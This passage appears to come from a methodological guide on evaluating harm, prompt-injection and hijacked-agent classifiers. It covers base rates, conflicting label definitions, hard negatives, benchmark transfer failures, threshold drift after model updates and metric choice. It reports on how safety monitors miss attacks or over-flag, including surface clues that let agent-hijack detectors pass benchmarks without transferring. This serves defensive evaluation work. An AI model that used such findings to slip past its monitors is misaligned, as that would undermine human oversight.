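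*Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix. The new human labels matched the original ones for 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from harmless to harmful and 12.3% changed from harmful to harmless. More than a quarter of the labels changed, but the base rate rose by only about three points, so two sets of labels can have nearly the same base rate and still differ on many texts.

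How HaloGuard compares with its rivals also depends on the definition of harm. Its larger version scored 84.5% on ToxicChat, 8.9 points above the best rival in the developers' table, but the table includes only strict-mode results for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard scored 82.8% in loose mode, and including that result would have cut the lead to 1.7 points.

### When the label depends on more than the text

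In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation by AI agents. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations in a hand-built set of 60 tool calls, with a false-positive rate of 9%. On instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals, with a false-positive rate of 10%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be 8.7% on the tool calls and 5.2% on the AgentDojo instructions. Nearly all of this difference comes from recall, since the false-positive rates are so similar.

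Ray concludes that a classifier built around harmful content transfers only partly to violations of an agent's rules. The difference in results suggests this, but the texts changed along with the definition of harm, and the samples are small. AgentDojo has 35 attack goals, so missing one lowers recall by almost three percentage points.

The AgentDojo labels also depend on information the classifier never received. An instruction counts as a violation because it came from an attacker, but Ray gave the classifier only the instruction, which may look like an ordinary request. When Ray had models from seven companies rate the instructions, the models agreed with one another more than with the labels.

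Another of Ray's experiments tested the effect of this missing information with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one version of each pair, the user had asked for the action, and in the other, the request came from an untrusted source. Classifiers were scored on how often they ranked the unauthorized version higher, with ties counting as half. A classifier that sees only the call cannot distinguish the two versions, so it scores 50%. When Ray included the source of the request, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 56% and one with 7 billion scored 97%. Evaluators should check that each classifier receives all the information that the target definition requires, or they may attribute a low score to its training data when the cause is missing information.

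### Labeling one sample under both definitions

To compare classifiers trained on different definitions, evaluators can label the same texts twice:

1. Draw one random sample from the texts that the chosen classifier will screen.
2. Label every text under both definitions, without showing annotators any classifier's score.
3. Report the overlap: how many texts are harmful under both definitions, under only one of them, and under neither.
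4. Set the thresholds so that both classifiers flag the same number of texts.
5. Score both classifiers against both sets of labels, and count how many texts from each overlap group they flag.

Comparing the classifiers at the same number of flags works better than comparing them at the same false-positive rate, because the two definitions disagree about which texts are negatives. It also gives reviewers the same workload for each classifier. Suppose each classifier flags K texts, and under one of the definitions T of those flags are correct and the sample has P positives. Then precision is T/K, recall is T/P and F1 is 2T/(K + P). K and P are the same for both classifiers, so under that definition all three metrics rank them in the same order.

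In the invented example, suppose another team trains a classifier on the narrow definition, and evaluators set both thresholds to flag 300 of the 100,000 outputs:

| | Broad-trained | Narrow-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Flags harmful under both definitions | 60 | 150 |
| Flags harmful only under the broad definition | 230 | 100 |
| Flags harmless under both definitions | 10 | 50 |
| Precision, broad labels | 97% | 83% |
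| Precision, narrow labels | 20% | 50% |
| Recall, broad labels | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Recall, narrow labels | 30% | 75% |

Each classifier outperforms the other under its own definition. If each team had tested only its own classifier on its own labels, they would have published a precision of 50% for the narrow-trained classifier and 97% for the other, which would have made the narrow-trained classifier look far worse.

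When harm is rare, evaluators must label many randomly sampled outputs to find even a few positives. To learn which classifier makes more correct flags, they only need to label the outputs that one classifier flagged and the other did not, because outputs flagged by both add equally to each total. In the example, that is at most 600 outputs. They still need the random sample to estimate recall, the base rates and the overlap.

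Annotators also make random mistakes, which lower measured precision when harm is rare. Evaluators can distinguish these mistakes from a real difference between definitions by having two people independently label some of the texts under the same definition. If they disagree as often as annotators using different definitions do, the difference in wording has little practical effect.

Language models can do part of the relabeling. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a team that relabeled texts from nine datasets under one set of 15 harm categories. Three models from different companies labeled each text, and the team accepted a label if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. They agreed on 20,133 texts, and human annotators examined the rest. A single existing guardrail would be a poor substitute for this process. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that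 three guardrails often gave different verdicts on the same text. A guardrail that supplied the labels would also have an unfair advantage if it were one of the classifiers being compared.

Severity tiers like those of Ding and colleagues are another option when one definition is simply stricter than the other, because one label per text works for both definitions. People still need to check tiers that a model assigns. In that study, the model's labels matched the final human labels for only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies.

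### What measurement can decide

Several of these researchers treat the definition of harm as a policy choice. Ding and colleagues point out that the social network X allows consensual adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, and that someone must still decide how to treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class. On this view, no metric can show which definition is right, because every metric is calculated from labels that already depend on a definition. In the example with 1,500 flags, the precision figures of 0.93 and 0.13 are both correct, each under its own definition.

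A team may not have to settle the definition of harm before choosing a classifier. If two classifiers flag the same number of outputs and one makes more correct flags under both definitions, it is the better choice whichever definition the team adopts. If each does better under the definition it was trained on, the team can use the counts of correct flags to work out how strongly it would have to prefer one definition to choose that definition's classifier.

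In the example with 300 flags, suppose that catching a narrowly harmful output is worth w times as much as catching one that is harmful only under the broad definition. The broad-trained classifier's flags are then worth 60w + 230, and the narrow-trained classifier's are worth 150w + 100. These are equal when w is about 1.4, so the narrow-trained classifier is better for a team that considers narrow harm at least twice as important, even if the team also wants to catch the broader kind. The broad-trained classifier is better if the team considers both equally important. If the team thinks flagging the broader kind is a mistake, only the 60 and 150 narrowly harmful outputs count in the classifiers' favor, and the narrow-trained classifier is clearly better.

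## Checking the harmless examples and the move to new data

Two teams that agree on what counts as harmful may still test their classifiers on different harmless texts. One may use everyday requests and the other harmless questions about poisons, break-ins and computer security. A classifier will usually flag far more of these questions than of the everyday requests, and converting both results to the same base rate does not correct for that.

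### The false-positive rate as a weighted average

Suppose the negatives in a test set are of several kinds. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of the negatives that each kind makes up, and F₁, F₂ and so on for the classifier's false-positive rate on each kind. The overall rate is

F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

The shares add up to 1 and describe the test set, while the separate rates describe the classifier at its threshold. Converting a result to another base rate leaves F unchanged, so the converted result is right only if the new data contain the same mix of negatives or the classifier flags every kind of negative equally often. Recall is also an average, taken over kinds of harm.

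The classifier for hijacked agents with an AUROC of 0.879 shows how much the mix of harmless examples can matter. Abbasi and colleagues report that it flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Their test set had 600 ordinary sessions and 225 hard negatives, so F is 0.727 × 0.118 + 0.273 × 0.387, or about 19%. The table gives precision at a base rate of 2%, and the 5% row is calculated from the same rates.

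| Hard negatives as a share of all negatives | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 13.1% | 10.7% |
| 27% (the test set) | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Replacing all the ordinary sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the base rate from 2% to about 0.6% would.

### Why the mix moves

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against using ROC curves to predict performance at a new base rate if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting’s On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the curves often remain valid at a new base rate. In an epidemic, for example, more people are infected, but the symptoms of infected people stay the same. They accepted that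 subclasses can cause problems, for example in detecting phone fraud. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and a promotion may attract one group more than the others. Similarly, a chatbot company that signs up a hospital will see more harmless medical questions.

Webb and Ting also warned about classes that depend causally on the features a classifier reads. Their example is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose each condition holds on half of all days, independently, and a classifier predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant. The golfer plays on 25% of days, and the false-positive rate is 33%. If the weather becomes pleasant on 80% of days, the golfer plays on 40%, but the false-positive rate doubles to 67%. Similarly, if a prompt counts as harmful when it concerns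 explosives and asks for working instructions, news of a bombing may bring both more harmful prompts and more harmless ones about explosives.

Doctors call a related problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes an invented test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In one study, which compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. At a base rate of 10%, its precision is then 78%. In a study of the general population, the test has a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%, so its precision at the same base rate is 50%. The higher false-positive rate alone would lower precision from 78% to 57%.

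### Harmless texts from different sources

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured false-positive rates separately for three kinds of harmless prompt: ordinary prompts, security-related prompts from public collections, and prompts written to resemble attacks. They did this for two classifiers they trained to detect prompt injection, one built on the pretrained language model DeBERTa and a simpler one that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs.

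| Harmless prompts | DeBERTa | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Security-related, from public collections | 31.4% | 46.2% |
| Written to resemble attacks | 48.1% | 33.2% |

On the ordinary test set, the DeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.988. It had fewer false positives than the simpler classifier on the public security-related prompts, but more on the prompts written for the test. A team that used only the second set as negatives could pick the wrong classifier for its traffic.

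Shire and Kim point out that these rates cannot predict performance in use unless the team knows how common security-related language is in the traffic. If prompts with such language made up 5% of the harmless traffic and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, the DeBERTa classifier's false-positive rate would be about 2.8%. At a security company where they made up half, it would be about 16%.

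Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa classifier scored 32% of the security-related and attack-like prompts at 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim tried every threshold in five training runs, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding the false-positive rate on the public prompts to 10%. The lowest false-positive rate they could reach while keeping F1 at that level averaged 22.6%.

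They also added hard negatives to the training data, which nearly eliminated false positives on the prompts written for the test but left many on the public prompts. An evaluation that used only negatives written in the same style as the new training examples would therefore overstate how much those examples helped.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found similar differences with activation probes for malicious prompts. Fomin trained a probe on all but one of 18 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. AUROC was 0.912 over all the left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets.

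Five of the datasets contained only harmless texts. The probe's false-positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly, which contains instructions and general questions, and 17.4% on Enron, which contains company e-mails. The other three fell in between, and the rate for all five together was 6.8%. If the probe's recall were 70% in both settings, its precision at a base rate of 1% would be 64% on texts like Dolly's and 4% on texts like Enron's.

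When Fomin included Enron e-mails in the training data, the false-positive rate on other Enron e-mails was only 0.8%. The probe may have learned that text formatted like an Enron e-mail is harmless, without learning much about what separates an attack from a harmless message. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time, so they contained information the probe could have used this way. But Fomin does not claim that this information caused the drop in performance. Removing 14 dataset-dependent features hardly changed AUROC, because other features made up for them.

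### Classifiers for hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested how well classifiers for hijacked agents handle rare attacks, unfamiliar tools and a new benchmark. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations, of which six did not test on a second benchmark or source and the other five did so only partially. One evaluation, for example, took its harmless sessions from one benchmark and its attacks from another, so a classifier could have separated them just by recognizing the benchmark.

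Their main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions written by a language model. The sessions cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, each with its own tools. There are 5,536 successful hijacks, 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 failed attacks. The researchers trained on about 70% of the sessions. They counted failed attacks as negatives in training but scored them separately in the test.

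They set each trained classifier's threshold to flag 80% of the positives in the training data and did not adjust it on test data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Its released rule flags a session if the model judges that any action does so. The table shows the results on AgentDrift.

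| Classifier | What it reads | AUROC | False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior model | Ten features, such as the number of tool calls and the length of tool outputs | 0.830 | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | The same features and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | The same features and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 4.5% | 23.8% |
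| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 22.1% | 7.3% |

All four would raise mostly false alarms if 2% of sessions were hijacked. A text model that reads every word of the session had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false positives on this test, but it did much worse on a second benchmark.

### Reversed rankings on unfamiliar tools

To imitate a company whose agents use new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names when they tested the classifiers. With all names visible, AUROC was 0.936 for the sequence model, 0.879 for the combined model and 0.830 for the behavior model. Hiding all the names reversed this order. The sequence model fell to 0.674 and the combined model to 0.787, but the behavior model never used the names, so it stayed at 0.830. The rankings switched when between 48% and 78% of the tool calls involved a known tool.

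The thresholds also failed when every name was hidden. The combined model's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the sequence model's rose from 4.5% to 74%.

The combined model adds a contribution from the tools to one from the agent's behavior. When it recognizes none of the tools, the tool contribution is the same for every session. In the researchers' tests on unfamiliar fields, this constant pushed every session toward "hijacked". It doesn't affect how the sessions rank, so the ranking depends only on the behavior features. Their weights are poorly suited to ranking sessions alone because the model learned them together with the tool features. The sequence model has a similar problem because it represents every unknown tool with a placeholder that never appeared in its training data.

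Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with this placeholder during training largely solved the sequence model's problem. Its AUROC with all names hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many names the researchers hid.

The order also reversed when the test data came from a field, such as medicine, that was left out of the training data. In all five fields, the combined model ranked sessions worse than the behavior model, and the sequence model did worse still.

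A threshold can fail on new data even when the classifier still ranks examples well. Another classifier turned each step into a numerical representation of its text, so it could process unfamiliar tool names. Its AUROC on the left-out fields was between 0.904 and 0.959, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on the standard test to 10.6% on web browsing, and its recall fell from 80% to 35% on banking.

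### The transfer test

For the second benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs from AgentDojo, in which five commercial language models acted as agents. The test had 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones. They trained each classifier on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo, then trained the same kind of classifier on AgentDojo to check whether it could learn the task there.

| Classifier | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
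|---|---|---|
| Behavior model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step representations | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the classifiers trained on AgentDrift ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance. The second column of scores shows that the features contained useful information about AgentDojo, although the behavior model's score was fairly low there too.

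Surface clues help explain the text model's failure. In AgentDrift, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and only 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. A rule that looked only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. A classifier may therefore score well on either benchmark by detecting how the sessions were produced rather than how hijacked agents behave.

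The mix of negatives also affected this test. Adding 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the harmless AgentDojo sessions raised the combined model's transfer AUROC from 0.473 to 0.626, because the model gave the unsuccessful attacks lower scores than the harmless sessions.

AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Llama version had ranked sessions slightly worse than the combined model on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo it still raised too many false alarms, flagging 17.3% of harmless sessions, which implies a precision of 9.6% at a 2% base rate. The Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. Its recall was almost the same on both, but at a 2% base rate its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

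The synthetic data limit how far these results apply. All AgentDrift sessions come from one generator, and the tools in its five fields probably overlap less than those of real companies. When the researchers ran a similar test on parts of AgentDojo, the combined model did not consistently do worse than the behavior model. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijack, so the transfer test cannot show which difference caused the failure. AlignmentCheck's result may be optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. The results are strong evidence that a benchmark score can fail to transfer, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

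### A better score and a worse filter

Synthetic test documents can also mislead a team that is choosing between classifiers. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training data. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. They used its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless documents. For the harmful ones, they had a version trained only to be helpful answer questions about dangerous knowledge.

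On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on labeled examples had 0.94. Running Sonnet on the entire training collection would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the small model. They also tried a two-step filter that used the small model and then Sonnet.

The filters were compared by training new language models on filtered and unfiltered data, then testing the models' dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Filtering with the small model alone lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% at the chosen threshold. Guessing would give 25%, so this filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The two-step filter led to slightly higher accuracy than no filtering.

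Chen and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Real documents may differ from the synthetic ones, and harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a model learn from examples. The experiment measured the new language models' knowledge and did not count how many real documents each filter wrongly kept or removed.

The two-step design could also have contributed. If Sonnet only rechecked documents that the small model had flagged, it could remove correct flags but not find harmful documents the small model had missed. This would explain a weaker filter, but not a result worse than no filtering, which may be partly due to chance. A two-point lead in F1 on synthetic documents did not show that adding Sonnet would improve the real filter.

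### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can fail even if the texts stay the same, because replacing the language model that an activation probe reads changes the probe's input. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model without changing the probe or its threshold.

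In the most extreme case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, but lowered AUROC only from 0.917 to 0.911. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts also received higher scores. At a base rate of 1%, precision would fall from 28% to 5%.

The main comparison had 18 tests covering 16 model updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. In the test where it fell that much, recall dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, since it measures only how the prompts rank.

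These counts do not measure how often a typical update causes trouble. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine tests, where the researchers had not used a preset rule to choose the models. Those tests also used a different prompt format from most of the others. All the models were fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

If the team has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, it can run them through the updated model and pick a new threshold that again flags 1%. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target without any new labels, but recall did not always return to its old level. In the Mistral case, recall was 35%, compared with 40% before the update.

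Checking the false-positive rate on one set of prompts can miss an increase on another. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by about 17% on ordinary test negatives, but on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous, it raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before.

### How to check a comparison

Evaluators can check whether a comparison depends on the choice of negatives in five steps:

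1. List the sources of the negatives and the number of texts from each.
2. Report each classifier's false-positive rate separately for every source, at a threshold set without the test data.
3. Estimate how common each kind of harmless text is in the traffic that the classifier will screen.
4. Calculate the overall false-positive rate with those shares, and only then convert precision to the reference base rate.
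5. Repeat the comparison on data that neither training set resembles.

In an invented example, classifiers E and G both have 80% recall. Half of the negatives in the test set are hard negatives and the rest are everyday requests, but only 2% of the negatives in real traffic are hard. The base rate is 1% in both precision rows.

| | E | G |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, everyday requests | 0.5% | 2% |
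| False-positive rate, hard negatives | 10% | 4% |
| Overall rate, test mix | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Precision, test mix | 13% | 21% |
| Overall rate, traffic mix | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Precision, traffic mix | 54% | 28% |

G has higher precision than E with the test mix, but lower precision with the traffic mix. Their overall false-positive rates are equal when hard negatives make up 20% of the harmless texts. A rough estimate of the share of hard negatives in the traffic is therefore enough to choose E here, as long as the true share is clearly below 20%.

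When harm is rare, almost any random sample of traffic consists mainly of harmless texts, so people or a language model can sort a sample into kinds and estimate the share of each. Even without labels, dividing the share of traffic that a classifier flags by 1 − b, where b is the base rate, gives an upper limit on its false-positive rate in that sample. It is an upper limit because some of the flags may be correct. If a classifier flags 0.8% of messages and the base rate is 0.05%, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.8%. If its false-positive rate on the test set was 5%, the test set's mix of negatives was probably much harder than the mix in the traffic.

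For the final step, evaluators need to check more than the dataset names. Some of the public collections in Shire and Kim's prompt-injection test also supplied training prompts, although a language model had reworded the training prompts and none of the test prompts appeared in training. Fomin's method is stricter because it leaves out an entire dataset. To apply it to two classifiers, evaluators should exclude from the test every dataset that contributed to either training set, including through rewritten examples. They should also try a simple text model that uses only surface wording. If that model separates the classes almost perfectly, classifiers may be able to score well on the test by using clues that will not appear in real traffic.

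## Choosing metrics for rare harm

The choice of metric can decide which of two classifiers ranks higher, even when both are tested on the same texts with the same labels. In the earlier F1 example, the lenient classifier C has the better recall (95%, against 70% for D), while the strict classifier D has the better false-positive rate (0.5%, against 5% for C).

| | C at 50% | D at 50% | C at 1% | D at 1% |
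|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

C leads on all five metrics at a base rate of 50%, but D leads on the first three at 1%. C still leads on balanced accuracy and the geometric mean because both use only recall and the false-positive rate, which have not changed.

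Baygin and colleagues sort 22 metrics by whether they change with the base rate when recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed. Half of them do. A metric that doesn't change is easier to compare across test sets, but it cannot show how many false alarms a team will face when harm is rare.

The next table covers the metrics that matter most for harm classifiers. As before, b is the base rate, R is recall, F is the false-positive rate and P is precision. The new symbol q is the share of all outputs that the classifier flags, which equals bR + (1 − b)F. The new symbol k is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed harmful output.

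| Metric | Formula | Moves with the base rate? | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | bR + (1 − b)(1 − F) | Yes | Missed harm, when harm is rare | When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad |
| Precision | bR/q | Yes | Missed harm | To forecast what share of flags will be correct |
| F1 | 2PR/(P + R) | Yes | Which kind of error is more common | To compare with papers that report only F1, at one base rate |
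| Average precision | Sum of (gain in recall × precision) | Yes | Results at any single threshold, and weak results for groups with little harm | When false alarms are the main cost and the threshold is undecided |
| AUROC | Probability that a positive outscores a negative | No | Results at very low false-positive rates | As a general check on ranking |
| Partial AUROC | Area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate f, divided by f | No | Results at the strictest thresholds in that range | When a team knows only the highest false-positive rate it can accept |
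| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | R at the threshold where F = f | No | Results at other thresholds | As the main comparison for rare harm |
| Balanced accuracy | (R + 1 − F)/2 | No | The number of false alarms | When both classes matter equally |
| Geometric mean of recall and specificity | √(R(1 − F)) | No | The number of false alarms | As above, when failure on either class should stand out |
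| Matthews correlation | (R − F) × √(b(1 − b)/(q(1 − q))) | Yes | Which kind of error is more common | As a one-number summary at one base rate |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | Area under 1 − F/R, plotted against 1 − b(1 − R)/((1 − b)R) | Yes | Most of the useful range of recall, when harm is rare | To summarize F1 over many thresholds when harm is common |
| Expected cost | kb(1 − R) + (1 − b)F | Yes | How uncertain k is | To choose a classifier or threshold for a known use |
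| Flags per 1,000 outputs | 1,000q | Yes, but only slightly when most flags are false alarms | How many flags are correct | To plan reviewers' work |

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is a poor metric for rare harm because a classifier that flags nothing can score higher than one that finds most of the harmful cases. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A classifier that flags nothing is 99.0% accurate, while one that finds 80 of the positives with a false-positive rate of 5% is 94.9% accurate.

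F1 avoids this problem, but it can mislead comparisons between models. Suppose a harm classifier has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on each of two language models. The first model, which researchers trained to misbehave, produces harmful outputs half the time, and the second does so 1% of the time. The classifier's F1 is 0.99 on the first model and 0.66 on the second, because its precision falls from 99% to 50%. On a model that produces harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, its F1 would be 0.17.

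A second team might test a worse classifier, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, on the first model only. The team would report an F1 of 0.92, which looks far better than 0.66, but the same classifier would have an F1 of 0.26 on the second model.

F1 also doesn't count the harmless texts that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Baygin and colleagues describe a classifier with 90 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 10 misses. Its F1 is 0.90 whether it correctly leaves 10 or 10,000 harmless cases unflagged, but its false-positive rate is 50% with 10 such cases and 0.1% with 10,000.

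Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out another oddity. When two classifiers make errors with the same total cost, F1 favors the one that flags more. One of Ferrer's test sets has 1,000 examples, 100 of them positive, and three of the classifiers in the comparison make 90 errors each:

| Missed positives | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.69 |
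| 45 | 45 | 0.55 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.18 |

A team may well prefer the first classifier because it finds all the harm, but with F1 the team can't choose how strong that preference should be. Ferrer also advises against comparing F1 between datasets with different base rates, because that amounts to changing the metric.

Guardrails with similar F1 scores can have quite different false-alarm rates. *Exstill* (2026) reports that one of the guardrails its developers built scored within a point of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on F1. On a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the developers' guardrail flagged 9.8%, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

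### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is ordinary accuracy converted to a base rate of 50%, as Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind your prevalence!*. A one-point gain in recall therefore raises it as much as a one-point drop in the false-positive rate. Among 100,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.1%, one point of recall is a single harmful output, while one point of the false-positive rate is 999 harmless ones. The geometric mean of recall and specificity involves nearly the same trade-off, and differs mainly in falling to zero if a classifier finds no harmful outputs or flags every harmless one.

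The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between flags and labels. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the labels. Researchers often recommend it for unbalanced data because it uses all four counts, but it still depends on the base rate. For a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, Baygin and colleagues calculate an MCC of 0.704 at a base rate of 50% and 0.074 at 0.1%.

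MCC can fall even when a classifier does better on both classes. Guesné and colleagues give an invented example in which a team stops using a model that predicts chemical properties on compounds it does not suit. Recall rises from 68% to 71% and the false-positive rate falls from 15% to 11%, but MCC falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the remaining compounds have a base rate of 90%, up from 60%.

Guesné and colleagues solve this by calculating MCC at a 50% base rate for both sets, which gives 0.538 and 0.610. For rare harm, a low reference base rate is again the better choice.

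Ferrer objects that, among classifiers with the same balanced accuracy, MCC gives a higher score to one that assigns nearly everything to a single class. In the test set with 100 positives, three classifiers have a balanced accuracy of 95%, but their MCC rises from 0.69 to 0.78 to 0.94 as the false-positive rate drops from 10% to 5% to zero. Favoring such classifiers is often appropriate when harm is rare. As with F1, though, how strongly MCC favors them depends on its formula rather than on any judgment about how bad each error is.

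### Expected cost and flags per 1,000 outputs

Expected cost makes that judgment explicit. The team decides how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, enters the base rate it expects in deployment, and adds up the cost of both kinds of error. Ferrer recommends this metric over F1 and MCC because the team sets the costs and base rate explicitly.

At a base rate of 1%, classifiers C and D are equally good when k is about 18, meaning that missing a harmful output is as bad as about 18 false alarms. C is better if k is higher, and D is better if k is lower. At a base rate of 0.1%, C is better only if k exceeds 180. A team that cannot agree on an exact value of k may still agree that it is well above or below the value at which the two classifiers are equally good.

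Ferrer also divides the classifier's expected cost by that of flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is lower. A normalized cost above 1 means the team would be better off without the classifier. If false alarms are as bad as misses (k = 1) and the base rate is 1%, C's normalized cost is 5 and D's is 0.8, so C does more harm than good.

A scenario from Baygin and colleagues shows how much money or effort the wrong metric can waste. They chose thresholds for one classifier on 2,000 validation cases and applied them to 2,000 test cases. The base rate was 10%, and a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm.

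| How the threshold was chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 60% | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest F1 | 78% | 70% | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 44% | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 95% | 35% | 0.515 | 274.0 |

The threshold with the best F1 had the highest cost. The threshold chosen for its lowest cost on validation data had the second-lowest cost on the test cases, because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on another.

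Expected cost assumes that reviewers can handle any number of flags. The number of flags per 1,000 outputs shows whether they can. At a base rate of 1%, C flags 59 outputs per 1,000 and D flags 12. A team that can review only 20 per 1,000 cannot use C at its current threshold, whatever the value of k. The flag rate depends little on the base rate when most flags are false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, C still flags 51 outputs per 1,000, but D flags only 6, half as many as before, because more than half of its flags at 1% were correct. Teams can also count flags in real traffic without labeling any outputs.

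### The dispute over AUROC and average precision

Except for areas under curves, such as AUROC and average precision, these metrics each describe a classifier at one threshold. When the threshold is undecided, researchers usually choose between AUROC and average precision, and many recommend average precision if positives are rare.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, illustrate the usual argument against relying on ROC curves with artificial data containing about 100 negatives for every positive. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision-recall curve for the same scores shows that most flags would be wrong. This warning is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, warns that AUROC can mislead on very unbalanced data because the many negatives may dominate it.

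McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that average precision is better for unbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Their first theorem puts the two metrics in the same form. For each positive, set the threshold at its score and find the false-positive rate F and the share of all texts flagged, q. Then average over the positives:

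AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of F/q

AUROC weights the false-positive rate at each threshold equally. AUPRC divides each rate by the fraction of all outputs flagged at that threshold. This fraction is small at strict thresholds, so false positives with high scores count for more.

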